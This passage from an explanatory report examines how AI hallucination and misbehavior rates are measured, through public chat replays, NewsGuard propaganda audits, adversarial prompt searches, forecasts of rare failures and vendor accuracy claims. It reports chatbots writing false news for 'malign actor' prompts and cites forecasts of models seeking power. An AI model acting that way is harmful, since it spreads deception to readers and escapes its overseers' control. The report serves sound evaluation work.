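Outside testers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when using OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

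Some individual errors are much larger than these averages. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a similar analysis with five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the predicted rates and the rates in real use. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11, so if the predicted rate was 1%, the real rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 11%.

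The predictions were worst for six behaviors that the researchers linked to tools and longer tasks, with errors about 37 times as large as for the others. This group included fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, the two behaviors closest to factual error. Hiding the model's reasoning from the grader roughly tripled the prediction error for concealed uncertainty, and outsiders usually can't see that reasoning.

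WildChat is also old, and its conversations are short. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. A greeting gives a chatbot little opportunity to make a factual error, so these conversations lower the measured error rate.

Testers can still use WildChat to compare companies, because every model can answer the same messages. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four developers. They asked GPT-5.4 to look for any behavior it considered misaligned, and acknowledge that it may favor other OpenAI models. Testers could replace that grader with a fact-checker and publish each chatbot's error rate on the same real conversations. This would be a user-weighted rate for WildChat's volunteers in 2023 and 2024. Only the developers have the logs needed to measure how much it differs from the rate for their users today.

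## Prompts chosen to produce falsehoods, and the search for the worst case

Replayed conversations show how a model does on the things people usually ask. Some testers instead write prompts they expect to produce falsehoods, to learn how a chatbot handles propaganda or how badly it can fail. The error rates they measure tend to be much higher, and a reader can't interpret them without knowing how the testers chose the prompts.

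### Ten false claims, three ways of asking

NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites and keeps a database of false claims circulating online, runs the best-known test of this kind. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard picks ten false claims for each round and puts each one to the leading chatbots in three ways, for a total of 30 prompts per chatbot. An "innocent" prompt asks about the claim neutrally. A "leading" prompt assumes the claim is true and asks for details. A "malign actor" prompt imitates someone who wants to spread the claim, for example by asking for a news story that reports it as fact. An answer counts as misinformation if it repeats the claim, even with a caveat urging caution.

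In August 2025, ten chatbots repeated the false claims in 35% of their answers (about 105 of 300), up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Rates for individual chatbots ranged from 10% for Claude (3 of 30 answers) to 57% for Inflection's Pi (17 of 30), according to Euronews (2025).

Whether the chatbots got worse depends on how refusals are counted. In August 2024 they declined to answer 31% of the prompts, and a year later they answered every one. In its press release, NewsGuard (2025) also gives a broader "fail rate", which counts both refusals and false answers and fell from 49% to 35%. The share of answers that debunked the claim must have risen from 51% to 65%, even though the false information rate nearly doubled. Among the prompts the chatbots answered, false answers rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. NewsGuard's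 explanation is that chatbots had gained web search and become readier to answer, but often trusted bad sources.

The 35% also averages over three very different kinds of prompt. Blachez (2026), in *Mistral’s Le Chat, Europe’s Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*, gives separate results for one chatbot, which NewsGuard tested in April 2026 on ten false claims about the war in Iran:

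| Prompt | False answers in English | False answers in French |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Malign | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All three | 15 of 30 (50%) | 17 of 30 (57%) |

The headline rate of 50% gives each type of prompt a third of the weight. Nobody has published how often people use each type, but equal use seems unlikely. If 90% of the queries about such claims were innocent, 9% leading and 1% malign, the same English answers would give a rate of 0.90 × 10% + 0.09 × 60% + 0.01 × 80%, or 15.2%. That rate would still apply only to queries about false claims in the news, which are a small part of what people ask a chatbot. The 10% rate for innocent prompts is also uncertain, because it comes from one false answer to ten prompts, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

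Pooling also mixes two kinds of failure. A false answer to an innocent prompt misleads the person who asked, and better sources would help with that. Someone who sends a malign prompt already knows what they want to write, and the harm falls on whoever reads the result, so the chatbot should refuse.

Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, report a test in which most of the failures were of the second kind. NewsGuard tested the voice versions of three assistants on 20 false claims, giving each assistant 60 prompts. Gemini Live repeated a false claim 14 times and ChatGPT Voice 13 times. One of these two failed on ten of its 20 malign prompts and the other on nine, but the article is inconsistent about which was which. Malign prompts produced 19 of the pair's 27 false answers, and their other 80 prompts produced eight, a rate of 10%. Amazon's Alexa+ repeated none of the claims.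 By the rule of three, its true rate on such prompts could still be as high as about 5%, or somewhat more because the 60 prompts came from only 20 claims.

Critics have complained that the leading and malign prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that this is "a feature, not a bug", because some users arrive with an agenda and propagandists use chatbots. This is a good reason to test all three types of prompt, but not to average their results. NewsGuard says that the types reflect "the full spectrum of actual user behavior", but this does not establish how common each type is among users, which is needed to weight the average.

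Prompts can also differ in how obscure their subject is. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network of websites, 33% of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found in their own test that chatbots rarely cited Kremlin-linked sites and agreed with false claims even less often. The few references to Pravda came almost entirely from narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Both results can be right, since a chatbot that finds only one source on a subject will tend to repeat it. Converting either result into a user-weighted rate would require knowing how often people ask about such details.

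### The 2026 audits and the trouble with ten claims

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate for January 2026 at just over 28%. In July, NewsGuard's *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) left the malign prompts out of the main figure and pooled the other two types as "typical user prompts". Eleven chatbots repeated pro-China false claims in 24% of their answers in English and 33% in Mandarin. The new measure comes closer to how often a chatbot misleads the person using it, but readers can't compare it with the earlier 35%. Without the malign prompts, Le Chat's 50% in English would have been 35% (7 of 20).

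In August, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reported that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk 24% of pro-China claims, a different measure from the earlier 24%. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk 53%, mainly because they often declined to answer.

Also in July, NewsGuard worked with the broadcaster NPR to test six chatbots, using innocent and leading questions about 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. NPR counted muddled answers as failures. Meta AI, for example, presented a fabricated story about Ukrainian soldiers in France as the work of a real magazine, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

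NPR also collected ordinary search results for the same questions, which most audits of this kind don't do. It counted a results page as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. This is an easy test for a search engine to pass, yet the chatbots still failed less often than the results pages did. The AI summaries of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, taken together, failed more often than the results pages.

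Google objected that the queries were "rare" and not representative of normal use. As with the planted web page about hot-dog champions, this is a fair objection to treating the result as a user-weighted rate, but not to testing whether propaganda works on people who do ask. Google also said that it had already updated some of the answers. After NPR shared the queries that failed on Bing with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Rerunning the same queries would therefore show an improvement even if nothing had changed for the queries NPR didn't try.

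Ten claims are also too few to show a trend. NewsGuard's rate was 28.5% in June 2025 (Talbot and Olson, *AI False Claims Monitor*, 2025), 20% in July (NewsGuard, *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor*, 2025) and 35% in August. The chatbots probably didn't improve that much in one month and then get far worse in the next. The claims change every month, and some are much more convincing than others. In June, six of 11 chatbots accepted that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran, a story that The Telegraph had also published.

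In June 2025, 11 chatbots gave a total of 33 answers about each of ten claims. If ρ, the similarity between answers about the same claim, were 0.2, the effective sample size would be about 45 instead of 330, and the margin of error would be 13 points instead of five. Under the same assumption, the margin on the difference between August 2024 and August 2025 would be about 18 points. The reported rise was 17 points, so the choice of claims could account for it. The fall in refusals from 31% to zero is much too large for the choice of claims to explain.

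### Hard prompts and the hardest prompt

NewsGuard picks claims because they are false and widely shared, whether or not chatbots have already failed on them, so its prompts are not an adversarially selected set like SimpleQA. Lin, Hilton and Evans published an early example of such a set, TruthfulQA, in 2021. Its questions are ones that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and many were chosen because OpenAI's GPT-3 had failed on them.

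The rate on such a set is still an average, and it can be far from the worst-case rate. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) showed how far in *Refusing the Impossible*, published in September. They wrote 270 impossible programming requests, such as using a software package that doesn't exist or counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. A good answer points out the problem. They gave each request once to each of 17 openly available models. An AI grader judged the answers, and it agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample.

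The models wrote code with no basis in reality for an average of 54% of the impossible requests, with rates ranging from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. The researchers also wrote 91 possible requests, each differing from an impossible one by only a small edit. The average rate on these was 5%, so the choice of requests changed the error rate about elevenfold.

The impossible requests also varied widely in how often models failed on them. All 17 models failed on eleven of the requests, and no model failed on another ten. If each model's failures had been spread at random across the requests, the expected number that all 17 failed on would have been about 0.002. Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between models explained 15%.

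Every model in the study looks much the same when judged by its worst prompt. MiniMax-M3 failed on a quarter as many requests as CodeLlama 7B, but there were eleven requests on which both failed. The worst-case rate over these 270 requests is therefore probably close to 100% for both, though one answer per request can't establish that. The worst case alone would give a buyer no reason to prefer MiniMax-M3, even though it is much better overall, and the average alone wouldn't show that the two models share weak spots.

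Those weak spots mostly look like ordinary requests. Models invented details for correctly spelled but fictional JavaScript packages 94% of the time, but were misled by misspelled names of real packages only 14% of the time. Larger models were far better at recognizing mathematical impossibilities, but only somewhat better at recognizing names that don't exist. Errors about package names are a security problem because an attacker can publish harmful code under a name that models tend to invent. The attack can work even if the error is rare across all requests, as long as it is predictable on one.

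Dasu and colleagues wrote their requests by hand and did not search for the worst ones. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) did search, within a clearly stated set. They gave models a question together with documents containing the evidence, and used software to search for rewordings that kept the same meaning but made the answer depart from the documents. GPT-5-mini's faithfulness to the documents fell by up to 50%.

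Because the rewordings had to keep the question's meaning, any user could in principle type one of them. But the software selected the worst it could find, so the 50% is weak evidence about a typical rewording. Sharma and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on faithfulness, but it seems to be an upper bound on faithfulness in the worst case, because a better search might find a worse wording. Ruling that out would require checking every permitted wording or a mathematical proof.

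### What ten tries can do

A searcher's success depends on how many attempts the searcher gets. Suppose two systems each have an average error rate of 0.5% over the same 100 prompts. One errs 0.5% of the time on every prompt, while the other errs 50% of the time on one prompt and never on the other 99. On a benchmark that uses each prompt once, both systems make half an error per run on average.

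If each attempt is independent and fails with probability p, the chance of at least one error in k attempts on the same prompt is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With the even system, ten attempts on any prompt have a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰) of producing at least one false answer. With the uneven system, someone who knows which prompt is bad can try it ten times and have a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of getting one.

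Without that knowledge, what the searcher does with the ten tries matters a great deal:

| How the searcher spends the attempts | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| One try on a random prompt | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ten tries on one random prompt | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| One try on each of ten random prompts | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Ten tries on the worst prompt | 4.9% | 99.9% |
| Ten tries on each of the 100 prompts | 99.3% | 99.9% |

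A searcher who repeats one randomly chosen prompt does worse against the uneven system, because that prompt is harmless 99 times out of 100. With 1,000 attempts the two systems are almost indistinguishable again, since the searcher can try every prompt ten times. But a searcher who has found the uneven system's bad prompt can reuse it or share it. The even system has no such prompt, so each new error takes about 200 attempts on average.

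A test that reports success by attempt budget gives this chance at several values of k, such as 1, 10 and 100. The curve means little unless the tester also states which prompts were allowed, how skilled the searcher was and whether the searcher could see each answer before choosing the next prompt. Calculating the later points from the first one is also risky, because both systems have a rate of 0.5% at one attempt, but the table shows that their rates at ten can be anything from 1.0% to 99.9%.

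False alarms become a bigger problem as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a grader wrongly marks 2% of correct answers as false, and the searcher stops at the first answer it flags. A system that never errs would then appear to fail within ten attempts 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and within 100 attempts 87% of the time. Someone therefore has to check each flagged answer by hand, which is manageable because a search produces far fewer flagged answers than attempts.

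### The worst of several answers

OpenAI's HealthBench, the set of health conversations that the Northwestern audit put to Google, comes with a measure called worst-of-k. The model answers each conversation k times, and a grader scores every answer. Worst-of-k is the average of each conversation's lowest score.

Worst-of-k shows how bad an answer an unlucky patient might get. Suppose a model's answers to a question about chest pain score anywhere between 40 and 80, with every value equally likely. Its average score is 60, but its expected lowest score is 40 + 40/(k + 1), which is 48 for four answers and 42 for sixteen. A model that always scores 60 would stay at 60, so worst-of-k penalizes inconsistency that an ordinary average doesn't show. Worst-of-4 and worst-of-16 scores aren't comparable, because the expected lowest score falls as k rises for any model whose answers vary.

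The "worst" in worst-of-k refers to repeated answers, and the measure still averages over conversations. If a grader scores an answer as 1 when it has no error and 0 when it has one, then 1 minus the worst-of-k score is

Σ D(q) × [1 − (1 − p(q))ᵏ], summed over all queries,

where D gives each conversation in the test the same weight. For k = 10 this is 4.9% for the even system and 1.0% for the uneven one, the same numbers as for ten tries on one random prompt. By this measure the uneven system looks about five times as reliable, although its worst prompt is a hundred times as bad. A developer worried about people who search for weaknesses would need to publish the lowest scores for individual conversations as well as the average.

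### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Worst-of-k and attempt budgets cover only the prompts that someone tried, and a product in use receives far more. Jones and colleagues, who defined worst-query risk, estimate it for many more queries than a test contains. They measure each test query's error probability and extrapolate from how fast the probabilities rise among the riskiest few.

The method first converts each query's probability p into a score,

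ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which spreads out very small probabilities so that the pattern is easier to see. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, the logarithm of that share should fall roughly along a straight line among the highest scores:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a below zero.

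The tester fits a and b to the highest scores in the test. The riskiest of n queries should be near the score that one query in n exceeds, so S = 1/n, and

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

Converting back gives the forecast probability, exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

Suppose a test has 1,000 queries, the riskiest of which produces an error 5% of the time and the tenth-riskiest 1% of the time. Their scores are −1.10 and −1.53, and the shares of queries at or above them are 1/1,000 and 10/1,000. A line through these two points has a slope of about −5.4. At a share of 1/100,000, the line gives a score of −0.24, or an error probability of 28%. For a million queries, the forecast is 44%. The tester should therefore expect a day of real traffic to include a query that fails about a third to half of the time, even though no query in the test failed more than 5% of the time.

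Jones and colleagues tested the method on behaviors such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power. They compared forecasts from small samples with results from samples up to a thousand times as large. For the misuse behaviors, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That accuracy is useful for deciding whether a failure is likely to appear at all after release, but a forecast of 2% could mean a true risk anywhere from 0.2% to 20%, which is too wide a range to publish as a product's error rate.

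They did not test it on factual errors, which would be harder. A tester can calculate the probability of a specified harmful text from the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of it. But a model can get a fact wrong in too many ways to list, so the tester would have to generate many answers to each query and count the errors. In the example, measuring the tenth-riskiest query at 2% instead of 1% lowers the forecast for 100,000 queries from 28% to 17%, and telling 1% from 2% reliably takes about a thousand answers to that query. A query that produces no errors in the test gives no usable score, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

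The method also requires the riskiest queries in the test to follow the same pattern as the riskiest ones in use. The uneven system violates this assumption. A sample of ten of its prompts has a 90% chance of missing the bad one, and the other prompts contain no sign that it exists. The forecast also applies only to queries drawn at random from D. Someone who searches for failures chooses the queries, and may find in ten attempts a failure that would occur once in ten million ordinary queries.

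### Is some error inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that the worst-case error rate can never be zero, under a very general definition of a language model. The paper treats a model as any computer program that turns an input text into an output text, and the truth as a function f that gives the correct output for each input. A model hallucinates if its output differs from that of f on at least one input.

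The proof uses the diagonal argument that Georg Cantor made famous in the nineteenth century. Write the possible models in a list, h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and the possible inputs in another, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. Now construct f as follows:

1. For s₁, let the correct output be something that h₁ doesn't produce.
2. For s₂, choose something that neither h₁ nor h₂ produces.
3. For each later input sᵢ, choose something that none of the first i models produces.

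Model h₅ is then wrong on s₅ and every later input, and each of the other models is likewise wrong from the input with its own number onward. So each model errs on infinitely many inputs. More training data wouldn't help, because the resulting model is also in the list.

The theorem is correct, but it shows less than the paper's title suggests. The function f is built to contradict the models, and the proof doesn't show that ordinary facts, such as birthdays or capitals, behave like it. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli also count any output other than f's as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, who don't count abstentions as errors, describe a program that looks up a fixed set of answers and otherwise abstains. This program doesn't contradict the theorem, because its abstentions are hallucinations under Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's definition.

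Suzuki and colleagues replied in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025). They accept the theorem and ask how likely a user is to encounter one of the errors. The probabilities in any fixed query distribution add up to 1, so for any small number ε, there is a length beyond which all inputs together have a probability below ε. Only finitely many inputs are that length or shorter, and with enough good training data a model can in principle learn the correct answers to them. Its error rate is then at most about ε, even if it is wrong on every longer input.

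Both results hold because one counts inputs and the other weights them by probability. Suppose the first input in a list has probability 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, and a model is right on the first 20 inputs and wrong on the rest. It errs on infinitely many inputs, and its worst-case error rate is 100%, but its user-weighted rate is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, July 2026), a theoretical paper, finds the same gap in a different setting. A program sees examples from an unknown language one at a time and must produce a new, correct string after each. For some collections of possible languages, no program can stop making mistakes, but a program can make them so rarely that their share of all outputs shrinks to zero. For example, a program that erred only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would never stop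 erring, but it would have made only 1,000 errors after a million steps. The paper also proves that other collections have a minimum error rate above zero, and that for one of them a program may never produce a single correct string. Whether errors can be made arbitrarily rare therefore depends on the task, although all the collections with such limits are uncountably large and very different from anything a chatbot has to learn.

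Neither Suzuki and colleagues' theorem nor this one gives an error rate for a real product. "Enough" training data could be far more than anyone will ever have. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of 20 words, so a model has to generalize from a tiny fraction of them, and the theorem doesn't show how well current models do that. The theorem also holds D fixed. In the example with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, an ordinary user would encounter an error about once in a million queries, but someone who knows that the errors start at input 21 can submit that input directly.

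## Advertised error rates: clinical notes and legal research tools

Some companies advertise low error rates to sell their products. A deployment claim is a statement by a developer or seller about how often a product errs in use. Buyers can rarely check these claims themselves, but outsiders publicly challenged them in two cases, involving AI-written hospital summaries and legal research tools sold as free of invented citations.

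### Fewer than one severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' condition and treatment. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Both limits equal 1 in 100,000, so the numbers alone don't show how a critical error differs from a severe one.

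In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces. The state's investigation had concluded that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product. Pieces denied wrongdoing, paid no penalty and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The settlement didn't resolve whether the stated rate was accurate, so it isn't evidence of the true rate.

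For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a metric for its AI's output, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how it was calculated, according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024). Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that the company can instead have an outside auditor substantiate its claims.

Both disclosures would change how a hospital interprets the advertised rate. Pieces had announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate is per summary, it allows up to 54 severe errors. If it is per statement, and a summary makes 30 statements, it allows up to 1,620. The method matters just as much, because a company that counts only the errors doctors report will get a lower rate than one that pays reviewers to compare summaries with patients' records, even if the summaries are identical.

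### How many summaries someone would have to check

Suppose the claim is that fewer than one summary in 100,000 contains a severe error. By the rule of three, a tester would have to check about 300,000 summaries independently and find no severe errors to support that claim with 95% confidence. At ten minutes per summary, that is 50,000 hours of work, or about 25 years for one full-time reviewer.

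If the reviewers find an error, or if they overlook some, the tester needs more. The required number is

n = μ / (p × d),

where p is the claimed limit and d is the share of severe errors that the reviewers catch. The value of μ depends on how many errors they find. It is the expected number at which finding so few would have only a 5% chance. For no errors, e^(−μ) = 0.05 gives μ = 3.00. For one error, the tester adds the chances of finding none and finding one, and e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.05 gives μ = 4.74. For two it is 6.30.

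| Severe errors found | Summaries needed if reviewers catch every error | If they miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 949,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 1,259,000 |

A single error in 300,000 summaries therefore supports only a limit of about 1 in 63,000. The tester also can't extend the test to 474,000 summaries after seeing the error, because that gives the product a second chance to pass. A product whose true error rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 has a 5% chance of passing the planned test of 300,000, but a 7.6% chance if the tester would extend the test after one error.

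A tester can estimate the reviewers' miss rate by planting known errors in some summaries, but the estimate is uncertain. If reviewers find 50 of 100 planted errors, they could be catching as few as 40% of errors, so a cautious tester would want 750,000 clean summaries instead of 600,000. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

Even an honest company could easily fail such a test. If the true rate were 1 in 200,000, half the advertised limit, a test of 300,000 summaries would find at least one severe error 78% of the time. For the test to have a 90% chance of finding none, the true rate would have to be about 1 in 2.8 million.

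All these calculations treat summaries as independent. But a patient who stays for ten days may have ten summaries, and a wrong diagnosis on the first day could reappear in all of them. The tester would then need more patients, since extra summaries of the same patients add little information. A new version of the model must also be tested on its own summaries, because the old ones came from a different system.

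### What software engineers had already worked out

Ordinary software poses the same measurement problem, and engineers have studied it for decades. John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories described the standard approach in *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering* (1993). An operational profile lists a program's operations and the probability that each will occur in use. It corresponds to the query distribution D. Musa built the profile in stages, starting with types of customer and user, then system modes, functions and finally individual operations. Testers then select test cases according to these probabilities, so that the failure rate in testing estimates the failure rate in use.

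A hospital summarizer is closer than a chatbot to the systems Musa had in mind. Its input comes from medical records, which a tester can group by ward, length of stay and diagnosis, whereas nobody can list everything people might ask a chatbot. The profile will still differ between customers. Suppose the severe error rate is 10 per 100,000 summaries in intensive care and 0.5 per 100,000 elsewhere. If intensive care supplies 5% of all summaries, the overall rate is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.5, or just under 1 per 100,000, and the advertised limit holds. At a hospital where intensive care supplies 20%, the rate is 2.4 per 100,000.

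Two papers from the same year argued that testing alone can't establish extremely low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered flight-control software, which typically must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years, or 342 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

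Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular shortcut, in which several teams write the same program separately and the results are compared. Experiments had shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. If the failures were independent, two versions that each fail on one input in 1,000 would fail together on only one in a million, but proving independence would take as much testing as the shortcut was meant to avoid.

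Multiplying error rates can also understate the risk when one AI model checks another. Suppose one model makes a severe error in 1 of 1,000 summaries, and a second model, which checks the first, misses 1% of severe errors in a test. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 100,000. But if the checker misses 30% of the first model's actual errors, because the same confusing records mislead both, the rate is 30 in 100,000. Shared failures are a realistic worry, since Dasu and colleagues found eleven impossible programming requests on which all 17 of their models failed.

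*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, makes a broader argument. If a system has run for some time without failing, and the tester has no other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about 50%. More generally, after n successes in a row, the chance that the next m cases will all succeed is roughly n/(n + m). After 300,000 summaries without a severe error, the chance that the next 5.4 million also have none would be 0.3/5.7, or about 5%.

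Other evidence, such as good design, experience with similar systems or mathematical proof, can raise confidence beyond what testing alone supports. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could raise confidence enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. A claim of one severe error in 100,000 summaries is far less extreme. A company that produces millions of summaries could test it, but would have to pay people to check hundreds of thousands of them.

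### Legal research tools and the Stanford test

The legal publishers' promises seemed easier to keep. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that its method "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". That method, retrieval-augmented generation, searches a legal database and gives the documents it finds to a language model, which writes the answer.

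Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these products with 202 questions. The Stanford-led team registered the questions publicly before running the test, so it couldn't pick the ones that the tools got wrong. There were four types:

- **General research (80 questions):** points of legal doctrine, what a court decided in a case, and practice questions for the bar exam.
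- **Jurisdiction or time (70):** disagreements between courts, overturned cases and recent changes in the law.
- **Factual recall (30):** simple facts, such as which judge wrote an opinion.
- **False premise (22):** questions from a user who misunderstands the law. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached a solar panel.

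Legal experts graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source didn't support. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| | Lexis+ AI | Ask Practical Law AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 20% | 42% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 62% | 25% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | about 17% | 33% |
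| Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | 21% | 46% | 44% |

The last row gives the error rate among complete answers only. Over all questions, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but mainly because it seldom gave a complete answer. When it did, the answer contained an error almost half the time.

Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include something false. If errors occurred at a constant rate per word, cutting Westlaw's answers to 219 words would lower its error rate from 33% to about 22%. On that rough assumption, length accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the two products' error rates.

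With 202 questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points for a rate of 17% and more than six for 33%. Grading adds further uncertainty, although agreement between graders was good for legal analysis. A fourth person, who hadn't seen the original grades, rescored 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not include Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters complained that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI to research cases and statutes, which was not its purpose (Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024)). LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the "nearly zero" quotation was about the untested Westlaw product.

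Both criticisms were fair, but Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw product. It granted access after the first version of the preprint appeared. The researchers ran their questions in late May and added the results to the June 2024 version. The Westlaw product, which Thomson Reuters had recommended for the job, hallucinated about twice as often as the tool the company had called unsuitable.

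Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed an accuracy of about 90% "based on how our customers use it". The tests used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The company suggested that one possible reason for the gap was that the Stanford team had included types of question that customers rarely or never ask.

The company didn't name those types, but the mix of questions can't easily explain the whole gap. Westlaw hallucinated on about 67 of the 202 questions. Even if customers never ask about false premises or simple facts, which made up 52 of the questions, Westlaw would have had to hallucinate on all 52 for its error rate on the other 150 to be 10%. But the tools were most accurate on false premises, and their error rates stayed high on general research. Customers' questions may still be easier within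 each type, and Thomson Reuters may have graded more leniently, but outsiders can't check either possibility without the company's questions and grading rules.

Magesh and colleagues agree that their questions don't represent ordinary use. They chose hard ones to test whether the technology had solved the problem, as the vendors claimed, and they warn that their result is not an unbiased estimate of the error rate across all legal queries. Only the vendors know what lawyers ask, and the researchers urge them to publish it. The 17% to 33% is therefore a benchmark rate. It refutes "nearly zero" as a general description of these tools, but they could still be 90% accurate on the queries users actually submit, which would leave errors in up to one answer in ten.

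### How both sides can be right about citations

LexisNexis also told Law360 Pulse that its own research showed a lower hallucination rate (Lerner). Its main defense was that it did not promise perfect answers, only that every linked citation would be "hallucination-free". It made this argument in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, a post that also advertised its lead over Thomson Reuters.

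This promise covers only whether each linked citation is real. Suppose a tool gives 100 answers with five linked citations each. All 500 links lead to real cases, but 17 answers misstate the law or misdescribe a case. Both the vendor's report of no invented citations out of 500 and a tester's report of errors in 17% of answers would be true. The vendor's rate is almost guaranteed to be zero, because a link can only lead to a document that exists. An invented case would have no link, so the promise would not cover it. LexisNexis does tell users to check any citation without a link.

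When the Stanford team asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it cited a real case. In another answer, the tool cited a California decision in support of a rule that the decision had overturned. A reader who clicked either link would find a genuine case, which could make the answer look more trustworthy than it was. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also have hallucination-free citations, if that means only that the cited cases are real.

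Others have confused the two measures. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) reports that the Stanford study found "fabricated citations" in 17% to 33% of responses. Many of those errors, however, involved real cases that the tools had described incorrectly.

Misdescribed real cases also reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 933 of which included a real authority cited for something it doesn't support. These counts can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many errors went unnoticed. But they show that checking only whether a case exists would miss many of these errors.

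### Newer tests

The Stanford results are for software from spring 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the results predate Lexis' Protégé and the version of Westlaw's CoCounsel released in August 2025.

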